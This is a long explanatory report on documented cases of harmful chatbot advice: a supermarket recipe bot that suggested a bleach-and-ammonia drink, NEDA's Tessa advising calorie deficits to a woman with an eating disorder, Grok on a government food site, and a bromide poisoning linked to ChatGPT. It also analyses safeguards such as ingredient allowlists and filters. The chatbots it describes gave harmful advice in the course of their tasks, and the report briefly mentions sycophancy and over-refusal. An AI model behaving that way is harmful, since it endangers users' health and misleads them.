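# Harmful advice from consumer chatbots and meal planners: documented cases, causes and responses

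## How consumer chatbots give advice, and how their failures become known

A consumer chatbot is a program that answers the public's questions in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, the most widely used, takes questions on almost any subject. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI work in much the same way, and supermarkets, charities and app makers offer more specialized chatbots under their own names. People ask them what to cook, how to lose weight, whether a symptom matters and how to handle problems in a marriage. Some of these products have suggested poisonous recipes, recommended diets too low in calories, advised people with eating disorders to lose weight, and given one-sided advice about partners and families.

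Each product runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, and then trained further to answer as an assistant. The company that trains the model is its developer, and the company or charity that offers it to the public is the deployer. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. A supermarket that pays for access to another company's model and builds a recipe page on it is only a deployer. The distinction matters when something goes wrong, because developers and deployers control different parts of the product.

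### From question to answer

When someone types "plan my meals for the week", that request is only a small part of what the model receives. The product puts a system prompt in front of it, which contains standing instructions that the deployer writes and the user normally never sees. A grocer's system prompt might call for a cheerful tone, a focus on food and a preference for items the shop stocks. If the deployer forgets to include something, such as a rule that every ingredient must be edible, the product depends on the model's training to supply it.

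The conversation so far comes next. The model keeps nothing between messages, so the product resends the earlier ones at every turn. If the user mentioned kidney disease ten minutes ago, her words are in the text, but if she mentioned it last month in a different chat, they are there only if the product has a memory feature, which stores notes about the user and pastes them in. The developer sets how much text the model can take at once. The deployer decides what to store, and what to drop when a conversation exceeds that limit. Some products also add web pages or entries from a recipe database at this point.

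Many products run a classifier on the incoming message. A classifier is a separate program that labels a message or an answer, for instance as showing signs of disordered eating. Depending on the label, the product may pass the message to the model, add an instruction to it, or skip the model and show a fixed text with a helpline number. Developers often supply classifiers with their models, and a deployer can use those, build its own or use none.

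The model then produces its answer one word fragment at a time, choosing each from the likely continuations of the text so far. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same request can produce a sensible plan one day and a poor one the next. The model generates the plan's calorie total in the same way, unless the deployer has connected a calculator or a food table. Whether the model asks a question back, adds a caution or declines the request (a refusal) depends heavily on the developer's training. A deployer can influence these responses by picking a different model, changing the system prompt or, where the developer allows it, training the model further on the deployer's own examples. The deployer took no part in the original training and usually cannot inspect it.

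A filter may then check the answer and block it, replace it or attach a warning. Strict filters also decline safe requests, which is called over-refusal. A meal planner that refuses requests containing the word "calories" will soon draw complaints from customers. Finally, the deployer's page displays the result with the branding and small print the deployer has chosen. A safeguard is any part of this chain meant to stop harmful advice: training, instructions, input checks, output filters, warnings or a human reviewer. Users see only the displayed result, so they cannot tell which part of the chain let a bad answer through, and journalists who investigate usually can't either.

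A dietitian asked for a meal plan would first ask about the client's illnesses, medicines, allergies, past weight, current diet and reasons for wanting a plan. She can see whether he is already thin, weigh him, write to his doctor and schedule a follow-up in a fortnight. A counsellor can notice what a client keeps avoiding, and can ask how the other person in a quarrel would describe it. Unlike a chatbot, both usually hold a licence or professional registration, which they can lose. A chatbot can also ask questions if the developer has trained the model to or the deployer has instructed it to, but it can only use what the user types, says or uploads.

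Human professionals can also give unsuitable dietary advice. The Star's *Should you take nutrition advice from a chatbot?* (2026) opens with Julie Bernstein, a 76-year-old whose doctor recommended chicken and steak for protein even though she had been vegan for decades.

### How many people ask

Young people now commonly ask chatbots for advice. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Only 20% of respondents in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI at least once a day, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. Gallup ran the survey online, which excluded young people without internet access, so the shares for the whole generation are probably somewhat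 lower.

The best current figures on health questions are American. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. The share is 44% among people under 30 and 17% among those 65 and over. A quarter of all adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Some use them for things clinics are bad at providing: 28% of adults want information quickly, 22% want it at little or no cost, and 18% want to ask about something they are uncomfortable discussing.

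Diet comes up nearly as often. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports an earlier Pew survey of 5,119 adults, puts the share who use chatbots for diet and fitness information at a quarter or less. Good Morning America gives the exact figure as 20%, the same as for medical advice. It describes this as a share of chatbot users, but Pew words the matching figure for information searches as a share of all adults. If the diet figure is also a share of all adults, about one American adult in five takes diet or fitness questions to a chatbot.

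Other surveys, which asked different questions, found similar results. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that 32% of US adults had done so in the past year. West Health (2026), which surveyed more than 5,500 adults with Gallup in late 2025, found that one in four, or over 66 million people, had done so in the past 30 days. The Associated Press interviewed one such user, Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old Texan, in a story carried by PBS (2026). When she has a question about a symptom from her weight-loss injections, she asks ChatGPT instead of calling her doctor.

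Davis is in a large minority. More than half of the users in the West Health survey turn to AI as a supplement, before or after they see a doctor. KFF found that 58% of those who had asked about their physical health later saw a doctor or other provider, but only 42% of those who had asked about their mental health followed up with a professional. Gallup reports that 14% of recent users skipped a visit because of what the AI told them, so they acted on answers that no professional would check. It projects this to 14 million adults, although 14% of the 66 million users would be about 9 million.

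A smaller but substantial share of chatbot use concerns personal troubles. In November 2025, researchers at RAND, a research institute, asked Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had ever used a chatbot for mental health advice. About one in five had, according to Psychiatric News' *One in Five Adolescents Uses Chatbots for Mental Health Advice*, and the researchers warned of the risk when young people do so without telling a clinician or trusted adult. The sample was 1,009 young people, 58.4% of those invited, according to AJMC. In a British poll by the Social Market Foundation, more than half of the adults who had turned to AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family, as Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reported in October 2026.

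In Pew's survey, 47% of those who use chatbots for health information called it extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and only 5% not too or not at all helpful. Such ratings are weak evidence of whether the advice was good. Someone whose meal plan contains 600 fewer calories a day than its label states has no way to know it, and may well be pleased with the plan. With relationship advice, sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice) would if anything raise ratings.

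### What counts as a failure

In this report, an advice failure is an answer that would harm a person who followed it or that is unsuitable for the person who asked. This definition does not depend on how the user felt or whether anyone was hurt, so a recipe for a toxic drink counts even if every reader laughs at it. It excludes sound answers that a reader misapplied.

A chatbot's answer can contain errors of fact, fit or omission. An error of fact is a false statement, such as a meal plan that gives the day's total as 1,800 calories when the meals add up to 1,200, or a list of edible plants that includes a poisonous one. An error of fit is advice that would suit somebody else. A modest calorie deficit is standard advice for an overweight adult but dangerous for someone recovering from anorexia. A plan full of bananas and potatoes is harmless for most people but risky for many with kidney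 disease, who have trouble clearing potassium. An error of omission leaves out a warning, referral or question that the person needed. For example, a fasting schedule may contain no false statements but fail to mention insulin.

Errors of fact, fit and omission need different remedies. A deployer can catch many errors of fact with a food table and a calculator, without knowing anything about the user. Catching errors of fit requires information about the user, which the product must either collect or infer. To prevent errors of omission, the deployer has to judge what to include, because people stop reading cautions if the product includes every possible one.

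Fit is also hard to judge when a user doesn't mention a relevant condition, such as diabetes. If every plan that ignores an unmentioned condition counts as a failure, almost any meal plan fails for somebody, but if none does, a product can avoid failures by never asking. The most workable test is probably what a competent professional would have asked before answering. A dietitian asks every new client about illnesses and medicines, so a week's diet plan produced without that question is incomplete, whoever the user is, while a request for a soup recipe does not call for a medical history.

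### What each kind of evidence can show

Much of what the public knows about these failures began with screenshots. A screenshot alone is weak evidence, because anyone can edit a web page's text before taking one, or crop out an earlier message that asked for a ridiculous answer. The evidence is much stronger when a second person enters the same words and gets a similar result, as reporters could do with a supermarket's meal bot. This shows that the product gave that kind of answer to that request at that time, but not how often it does so or whether anyone acted on the answer. A failed attempt to reproduce the answer proves little, because answers vary by chance and companies change their models and system prompts without notice.

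A case report, a clinician's published account of one patient, documents the medical details well but often has little evidence of what the chatbot said. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a man of 60 with hallucinations and a measured blood bromide level of 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range (7.3 milligrams per litre). He told his clinicians that he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. They had no record of the conversation and wrote that "we will never be able to know with certainty" what the output was. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It noted that context matters, but contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This result makes the patient's account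 more credible but does not confirm it, and it cannot show that he would have avoided bromide without ChatGPT.

Lawsuits can supply the full chat logs that clinicians lack, because the user or the family may have them. The complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, often quotes from the log at length. But one side's lawyers choose the passages, and the complaint's claims are unproven allegations. An American judge's refusal to dismiss a case at the outset does not verify them, because at that stage the court generally takes the stated facts as true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. If the parties then settle, no court may ever rule on what happened.

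None of this shows how often chatbots give harmful advice. In an audit study, researchers measure a failure rate by sending prepared questions to a product and grading the answers. If 20 out of 100 answers are unsafe, the failure rate is 20% only for those questions, which the researchers may have chosen because they are hard. The rate among the questions people really ask could be far lower. It could also be higher if real users ramble, leave out important details or continue for hours, while the test uses single, tidy questions. Researchers who connect directly to a developer's model may also bypass the consumer product's system prompt, memory and filters, and so test something that no customer uses. Results also become less relevant as developers replace the models tested.

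To separate a chatbot's effect on people from their reasons for using it, researchers need experiments that randomly assign who gets which answers. In the Gallup study of young people, those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but as Gault relates, the researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads to the chatbot, the chatbot affects their social lives, or something else explains both. Because no ethics board will let researchers prescribe a starvation diet, experiments measure milder outcomes, such as what people intend to do after one conversation, and researchers can only infer serious harm from those results.

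### Why incident databases give no rate

Several projects collect reports of failures. The most relevant here is the AI Incident Database, which gathers news stories, papers and public submissions and groups those about the same event. The bromide case is incident 1166, which has five reports about one patient, and the editors put the word "Reportedly" in its title. Such a collection shows that a type of failure has occurred, roughly when, and with which products. Counting its entries is not a sound way to judge whether chatbots are becoming more dangerous or which brand is worst.

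The number of entries in the database cannot show how often chatbots cause harm. That rate is the number of harms divided by the number of conversations, and the database has neither total. A person who feels faint on a bad diet may never connect it with the chatbot's advice, or may tell nobody. Entries also depend on press coverage, so a famous product gets more of them than an obscure one with the same faults, and a year of heavy coverage gets more than a quiet year. Surveys measure how many people use chatbots, but only the companies can count conversations, and even they seldom see what a user did afterward.

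A hypothetical example shows how widely the rate of harmful advice could vary for the same number of reported cases. Suppose a database gains ten cases of harmful health advice in a month when 66 million people each ask for such advice once. That is one reported case per 6.6 million conversations. If only one harmful answer in a thousand reaches the database, the true rate is one in 6,600. If people also ask ten times a month, it is one in 66,000. The database contains nothing that would show which rate is correct. Drug regulators have the same problem with reported side effects, though they can at least estimate how many prescriptions pharmacists have filled.

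## A supermarket recipe bot and a charity's helpline bot

A well-documented case can show where a failure occurred, although reported cases can't show how often such failures happen. In two cases from 2023, the organisations that deployed the chatbots relied on someone else's model or service. PAK'nSAVE, a New Zealand supermarket chain, put a recipe generator online that accepted almost anything customers typed. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered visitors a chatbot that had done fairly well in a clinical trial, but the vendor then added a feature that the trial had not tested.

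### Recipes from whatever was in the cupboard

PAK'nSAVE launched the Savey Meal-bot on 8 June 2023. Customers typed in at least three leftovers, and the bot wrote a recipe combining them with a few pantry staples, according to PAK'nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023). Staff at the chain's Thames store tried it before the launch and made chicken fried rice and a coconut banana bread pudding. By 10 July more than 33,000 people had used it. That month the parent company, Foodstuffs, presented unusual ingredients as part of the fun in its release *PAK'nSAVE Savey Meal-bot* (2023) and gave a "Smarties Surprise Tart" as an example.

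The model came from OpenAI, though the version is uncertain. In *New Zealand Supermarket Rolls Out AI-Based Bot To Reduce Food Waste*, Pekic calls the tool "ChatGPT-3-powered", which combines the names of two OpenAI products, the GPT-3 model and ChatGPT.

Customers first shared recipes that were unpleasant, such as an Oreo and vegetable stir-fry. Then they began to enter items that aren't food. Liam Hehir, a political commentator, entered water, bleach and ammonia and received a recipe for "aromatic water mix", which the bot recommended as a refreshing non-alcoholic drink. Others got recipes for a sandwich spread with ant-poison jelly and a turpentine-flavoured French toast called "methanol bliss".

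Press accounts differ on which gas Hehir's drink would have given off. The Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe*, had chlorine in the headline, and The Daily Beast repeated it. The New Zealand outlet Newshub and the Australian broadcaster SBS reported chloramine. Gizmodo's *Supermarket AI Offers Recipe for Mom’s Famous Mustard Gas* names a chemical weapon unrelated to household cleaners, but the editors corrected the text to chloramine on 11 August 2023. Chloramine is right, because household bleach contains sodium hypochlorite, which reacts with ammonia to form chloramine vapours. Bleach releases chlorine gas when mixed with an acid, and Hehir had entered no acid. Both gases injure the lungs, so the recipe was about as dangerous as the headlines suggested.

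### Why the model complied

Outsiders can only infer the bot's system prompt from its output, which typically had a jaunty title, a cheerful line or two and a method. The page presumably inserted the customer's words into a fixed request such as "write a fun, easy recipe using these leftovers". If so, the request the model received after Hehir typed his entries already described bleach as a leftover.

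A language model is likely to answer a request for a recipe with a recipe. Published recipes almost never discuss whether an ingredient is edible, because their authors were cooking with food. The bot also used every ingredient it was given. When Gizmodo entered radishes, Oreos and the cannabis extract CBD, it produced a "Radish Oreo CBD Salad". Using every ingredient makes sense in a tool for using up leftovers, but it meant that the bot would not simply leave out the bleach.

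The developer's training might have stopped the recipe, since ChatGPT already declined requests for poisonous gases at the time. But Hehir asked for a drink and didn't mention gas, so the danger was harder to recognise than in a direct request. The deployer's template had made a chemistry question look like a cookery question. If the bot ran on an older GPT-3 model, it also had less training in refusal than ChatGPT. Nobody checked the finished recipe either, as the site warned users.

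A list of permitted ingredients would have stopped the request before it reached the model. A supermarket can make this list from its own stock records of foods, leaving out cleaning products. Ordinary software then checks each ingredient the customer enters against the list. It accepts "water", but if the customer enters "bleach" or "ammonia", the page prompts for a different ingredient and sends nothing to the model. This check gives the same result every time, and a tester can confirm that it works before launch.

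The software has to match the whole entry to a known food. "Ant poison flavoured jelly" contains the word "jelly", so a program that searched for any known food within the entry would accept it. A drop-down menu avoids the problem.

The alternative, a list of banned items, is much weaker because the deployer has to think of every poison, brand name and misspelling in advance. Missing one may give a customer a recipe with drain cleaner in it, whereas a gap in a permitted list only stops a customer from using an ingredient such as Japanese mayonnaise until somebody adds it. A permitted list still leaves some dangers, such as undercooked chicken or peanuts served to someone with an allergy, so the recipe itself also needs to be checked.

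### "A small minority"

Foodstuffs told The Guardian that "a small minority have tried to use the tool inappropriately". Users had to confirm that they were at least 18 and would use the bot only to produce recipes. The terms did not guarantee that a recipe would be "suitable for consumption".

The company had a point, because the people posting these recipes were testing the bot and did not plan to eat the results. Hehir, for example, knew what bleach and ammonia do, and he told Newshub that "you'd have to be a real idiot" to make the drink.

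But the misuse was easy to foresee, and Foodstuffs had foreseen it. Its spokesperson told Newshub that the safeguards included "rules to prevent the use of items that aren’t ingredients". Those rules failed on two of the most common household cleaning products. Hehir thought that a check for dangerous ingredients would not have been hard to add. An hour of deliberately silly entries would have revealed the gap, but the staff trial that the company publicised had used leftovers. In a December 2023 release published by Scoop, *Ham-azing! PAK’nSAVE’s Savey Meal-bot Gets A Christmassy Update*, the company recommended the bot as a free way to entertain children over the summer holidays, with a grown-up supervising the cooking. A child might enter cleaning products without meaning to misuse the bot. The courts would have to decide whether small print protects a deployer in such a case.

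Foodstuffs promised to keep fine-tuning its controls and seems to have tightened them quickly. When Newshub tried the bot, it mostly failed to recognise what the reporters entered. In its December release, the company said it had updated the bot to feature turkey, ham, brandy snaps and pavlova. This suggests that the bot by then worked from a list, though the company did not say so.

The bot stayed online for another year. Newshub's sponsored article *How to save money and waste less food* (2024) reported that it had produced 96,803 recipes in 113,158 sessions by February 2024. PAK'nSAVE retired it on 28 March 2025, after 144,000 visits and about 88,300 unique recipes, and gave no reason. The final recipe count is lower than the earlier one, probably because it leaves out duplicates. If a visit is the same as a session, people used the bot far less in its last 13 months than in its first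 eight, so declining interest may be as good an explanation for its retirement as any other.

### Tessa as the researchers tested it

A permitted list works for recipes because a shop can list every food it sells. The designers of Tessa, the charity's chatbot, restricted its answers instead, because nobody can list every question that a person worried about her weight might ask.

Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, Stanford and other universities built Tessa with money from NEDA. It ran on the platform of X2AI, a company later renamed Cass. Tessa led users through an introduction and eight conversations, based on cognitive behavioural therapy, about subjects such as the thin ideal, critical comments and exercise. People wrote all its replies in advance, and the program chose among them by rules. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said that by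 design "it couldn't go off the rails".

Her team's trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to either the chatbot or a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen more in the chatbot group, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect. General eating disorder symptoms had improved more in the chatbot group at three months but not at six, and depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups. But the odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high with the chatbot. Since the comparison group was only on a waiting list, some of the benefit may have come from receiving any attention at all.

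Scripted answers could still go wrong. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) reviewed 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. When Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat", and the scripted reply told her to pat herself on the back. The team replaced such praise with neutral wording, but the new reply still did not address the plan to stop eating. Some of their repairs caused new faults. Because any later change can do the same, they advised reviewing transcripts regularly even after a program is finished.

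The researchers had also screened out people who already had an eating disorder and referred them elsewhere. The evidence therefore covered a scripted program for women at risk of one. NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022 for at-risk visitors, but people with eating disorders could reach the page too.

### The upgrade and the advice

Later in 2022, Cass added generative AI to its chatbots, including Tessa, its chief executive Michiel Rauws told The Wall Street Journal (*How a Chatbot Went Rogue*, 2023). Tessa could now write new answers as well as pick from its script. The charity's website still offered it under the same name, and the evidence for it was still the same trial. Sharp, Torous and West warn in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (2023) that, in general, results for a rule-based chatbot may not hold for one with AI, and results for an AI chatbot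 may not hold after an upgrade. They also doubt that Tessa was ever purely rule-based, because Chan and colleagues had used an algorithm to judge whether a user's reply was positive or negative. But that algorithm only helped to choose among prewritten replies, so the upgrade was a much larger change.

In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an eating disorder consultant who had had an eating disorder since childhood, heard that NEDA was closing its helpline and tried its chatbot, Tessa. According to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*, one of her questions was whether there was a way to lose weight safely "without engaging my eating disorder". Tessa said yes and recommended a weekly weight-loss target, a daily calorie deficit and regular weighing. It also suggested that she measure her body fat with calipers, according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down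 Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*.

Doctors told The Wall Street Journal that the advice was inappropriate for someone struggling with a disorder such as anorexia. Rauws said that Cass had restricted the feature to authoritative sources and attached disclaimers to its answers. Authoritative sources contain plenty of weight-loss advice that is sound for other people, so that restriction could not have kept such advice from Maxwell. She had stated her condition in her question, so the product did not have to infer it.

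A NEDA official publicly called Maxwell's account a lie but deleted the comment after seeing her screenshots. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, then got similar advice from Tessa. Both the charity and the vendor acknowledged the failure. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after it received the screenshots.

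Cass later counted about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 that users and Tessa exchanged over that holiday weekend, NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said in The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). The total includes users' own messages, greetings and scripted lines, so a rate of one in a thousand is less reassuring than it sounds. The share of people asking about weight who got dieting advice would be more useful, but neither organisation published it.

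### Who knew about the change

Thompson first said that the bot should not have been able to give such advice. TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* quotes her as saying that the arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". The charity blamed "bad actors" for tricking the bot. Thompson also quoted Rauws as saying that Cass was still trying to find out how "a closed system" had delivered such content.

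Rauws soon gave a different account. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), he said that a "systems upgrade" in 2022 included an "enhanced question and answer feature" and that NEDA's contract covered it. Thompson replied that Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. NEDA paid nothing for the service.

Both statements may be true, since a contract can permit upgrades without anyone at the charity hearing about a particular upgrade. But neither organisation appears to have known what kind of system it was running. If Thompson quoted Rauws correctly, the vendor's head was still describing Tessa as a closed system months after his company had made it an open one.

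NEDA had received warnings. In October 2022 it passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorder charity, in which Tessa urged her to choose fruit over "unhealthy" snacks. Cass removed the wording. Rauws says it belonged to the script, while Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team never wrote it, so its origin is unclear. The screenshots are also hard to reconcile with Thompson's statement that 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend without complaints to the charity. Rauws says NEDA reported a second bad answer in early 2023, this one from the generative feature. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. If he is right, someone at NEDA had seen the new feature's output months before Maxwell did, perhaps without realising what it was.

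### What would have caught it

The simplest protection is a rule that the vendor cannot change the chatbot without the deployer's consent. The contract requires the vendor to announce each change. Before accepting a change, the deployer tests the new version with a fixed set of questions, including one from a person with an eating disorder who wants to lose weight. If the answers are bad, the deployer keeps the old version. After a change, someone reads a sample of real conversations.

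None of this takes much staff time. Chan and colleagues' reviewers needed at most two hours to read 4,000 to 5,000 lines of transcript. At that speed, one person could have read all 25,000 messages from the holiday weekend in about 11 hours, and ordinary weeks had far fewer messages.

An automatic check on each message or answer is a second safeguard. Reddy and Reddy (2025), in *Preventing Another Tessa*, compared several such checks on a simulated eating disorder chatbot that ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model. They counted how many of 50 requests for unsafe dieting content each check blocked.

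| Method | Unsafe requests blocked, of 50 | Text processed, relative to no safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No safety instructions | 2 | 1.0 |
| Strict system prompt | 11 | 1.4 |
| List of banned words and patterns | 26 | 1.0 |
| Model judges the request first | 47 or 50 (the paper gives both) | 2.1 |
| Model judges the draft answer | 50 | 2.1 |
| Model answers and judges itself in one step | 50 | 1.5 |

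The banned list missed almost half, mainly because people can ask about dieting indirectly or in euphemisms. The perfect scores deserve caution because another model wrote the requests, and Reddy and Reddy do not report how many of their 50 safe requests each method blocked. A filter that blocked every request would also have scored 50. A larger model would also probably follow a strict system prompt better than Gemma 2 did. The more dependable findings are that instructions alone were weak and that checking the answer before the user saw it helped.

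Reddy and Reddy also list weak control over changes as a cause of Tessa's failure, but they describe Tessa as a scripted program throughout, which Rauws's account contradicts.

Some researchers have continued to use scripted chatbots. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a different rule-based chatbot for people waiting for eating disorder treatment.

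### The helpline that closed

Tessa's failure mattered more because NEDA was closing its human-staffed helpline. The helpline had run for more than 20 years and served nearly 70,000 people in its last full year, with a handful of paid staff and many volunteers. On 27 March 2023 the staff told NEDA that their union vote had been certified, and four days later they learned they would lose their jobs.

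NEDA denied any connection. In WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, the charity's managers pointed to a doubling of contacts since the pandemic, many from people in crisis whom volunteers were not trained to help. Replies could take 6 to 11 days, and new reporting duties had raised the charity's insurance costs. These difficulties were real but do not explain the timing. The staff's union filed an unfair labour practice charge, according to WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023). In Tech Workers Coalition's *Chatbots Can’t Care Like We Do* (2023), the workers wrote that NEDA had "eliminated our jobs and left a chatbot in our place".

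Thompson later maintained that the helpline and Tessa had been "two separate decisions" and that the charity had never meant to suggest that a chatbot could offer the same human connection. But on a recorded call on 31 March, the chair of NEDA's board had told staff that the helpline would wind down "with a transition to Tessa", expected around 1 June. Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had designed Tessa as a separate resource, not a replacement for people. By June, visitors had neither the helpline nor the chatbot, and NEDA referred them to a general crisis text service and to material on its website.

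### Grok on a government food site

In February 2026 Realfood.gov, the website for the Trump administration's new dietary guidelines, invited visitors to "Use Grok to get real answers about real food". Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok. Government Executive's *Trump’s nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026) reported that after journalists sent questions on 9 February, the site replaced the name with "AI" but still linked to Grok. A White House official confirmed that the link led to the publicly available version. The White House and the two departments responsible did not answer questions about what safeguards were in place or whether a contract existed.

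Like the Savey Meal-bot, the site accepted any input. 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum* found that the question box sent visitors to Grok, which also answered a question about the most nutritious part of the human body to eat. Such stunts reveal little about the risk to people planning ordinary meals.

The website urged Americans to eat more protein, but when asked an ordinary question about it, Grok recommended the traditional daily amount (Mullin, 2026, *RFK Jr. Says Americans Need More Protein. His Grok-Powered Food Website Disagrees*; Futurism, *Veggie Tales*). Grok's answer was not necessarily worse, since the traditional figure has long had wide scientific support. But the contradiction suggests that nobody had adapted the chatbot to the guidelines it was supposed to explain. Alyssa Moran, a nutrition policy researcher quoted in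 STAT News' *We tested the government’s official new AI nutrition tool*, said that such models need much more testing before a government promotes them.

Even a thorough test would have covered only the version of Grok running that week, because a website that links to the public version gets each update as soon as xAI releases it. One such update, in July 2025, had caused Grok to produce antisemitic posts.

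## Statements moved from one context to another: the bromide case and AI search answers

Cass, the company behind Tessa, had restricted the chatbot to authoritative sources, but Tessa still gave dieting advice to a woman with an eating disorder. The advice was probably sound for the overweight adults its writers had in mind. Most statements about food depend on unstated conditions, such as who should follow them, what a substance is for, or whether the writer is joking. The title, the author and the surrounding text make these conditions clear on the original page. A language model can omit that context when it repeats the statement in reply to a different question, and a sentence that was true or harmless in its original context can then be dangerous as an answer about what to eat.

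### The man who gave up chloride

The best-documented example is the 60-year-old man with bromism, or chronic bromide poisoning. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, describes how he came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first said he took no medicines or supplements. A physical examination found nothing wrong. He was very thirsty but distrusted the water he was offered, and at home he distilled his own. Within a day he was seeing and hearing things and had tried to escape, so doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. They treated him with intravenous fluids and the antipsychotic risperidone.

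As he improved, he was able to explain that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised that everything he found was about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by giving up chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He had also noticed acne, small red growths on his skin, tiredness, insomnia and slight unsteadiness, all of which fit bromism. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still stable without medication two weeks after his discharge.

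His experiment was based on a misunderstanding of health advice about salt, which focuses on sodium because of its effect on blood pressure. Switching to sodium bromide replaced the chloride but kept the sodium. Ordinary salt substitutes keep the chloride and replace the sodium with potassium. A dietitian who heard his plan would almost certainly have asked why he wanted to avoid chloride.

Bromide was once an ingredient of many sedatives and headache remedies, and in the early 20th century it may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions. Cases of bromide poisoning fell sharply after American regulators removed it from over-the-counter medicines between 1975 and 1989. Bromide ions are close to chloride ions in size and charge, so they can pass through the chloride channels of nerve cells and disrupt the brain's electrical activity, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic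 dilemma*. This similarity also makes bromide a reasonable substitute for chloride in some chemical products. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) reports that the kidneys retain bromide in preference to chloride, which helps it build up in the body. The standard treatment is large amounts of intravenous saline.

### A chloride reading that could not be right

The patient's first blood tests showed 126 millimoles of chloride per litre, well above the normal range of 98 to 108. This usually indicates dehydration or too much salt, but the man had stopped using table salt months earlier. The laboratory had measured chloride with an ion-selective electrode, a sensor that also responds to bromide when there is enough of it. According to *Bromisoval-induced bromism with status epilepticus mimicking Wernicke’s encephalopathy*, bromide produces a stronger response than chloride, so each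 bromide ion can register as more than one chloride ion.

The mistake showed up in a routine calculation called the anion gap. Positive and negative charges in the blood must balance, but laboratories routinely measure only some of the ions that carry them. Doctors take the sodium, which is positive, and subtract the chloride and bicarbonate, which are negative. The remainder is usually somewhere around 10 and reflects negative ions that nobody measured. For this patient the sum was:

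141 (sodium) − 126 (chloride) − 36 (bicarbonate) = −21

A gap that far below zero would mean much more negative charge than positive, which is impossible, so one of the three numbers was almost certainly wrong. His high bicarbonate was another hint, because bicarbonate normally falls when chloride truly rises.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of his real chloride level. His bromide level of 1,700 milligrams per litre equals 21 millimoles per litre, which matches the gap of −21 only by coincidence. If his gap would otherwise have been 10, chloride and bromide together made up 141 − 36 − 10 = 95, which leaves about 74 for chloride. The electrode had therefore read 21 units of bromide as 52 of chloride, or about two and a half for one. This estimate is crude, since the two samples may date from different days, but it agrees with the doctors' view that he was short of chloride, although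 the test appeared to show the opposite.

The false chloride reading helped the doctors identify bromism, and the larger obstacle was that the man had not told them about the bromide. According to the case report, the negative anion gap made them suspect that the reading was false, and they consulted Poison Control. Normal levels of aspirin-like drugs and blood fats ruled out other causes, leaving bromism as the most likely explanation before the patient had mentioned bromide. Packer, a psychiatrist and Psychiatric Times columnist, instead writes that the results did not signal bromism until the man's exposure became known.

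Packer recalls a diabetic man who drank six or seven bottles a day of Bromo-Seltzer, a stomach remedy that once contained bromide. His doctors attributed his high chloride reading to laboratory error until his wife took a blue bottle of it out of her purse. *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* (Rayamajhi, Sharma and Iftikhar, 2023) describes a patient with no clear history of exposure, whose chloride level was lower when measured by another method.

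### What he may have asked

The doctors had no chat log, only the man's memory. He told them he had read that chloride can be swapped for bromide, and they thought the statement had probably concerned some other purpose, such as cleaning. They judged from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 only what chloride can be replaced with, and its answer also included bromide. Live Science later reported that they had asked about ways to remove chloride from the diet, but the case report has no such wording.

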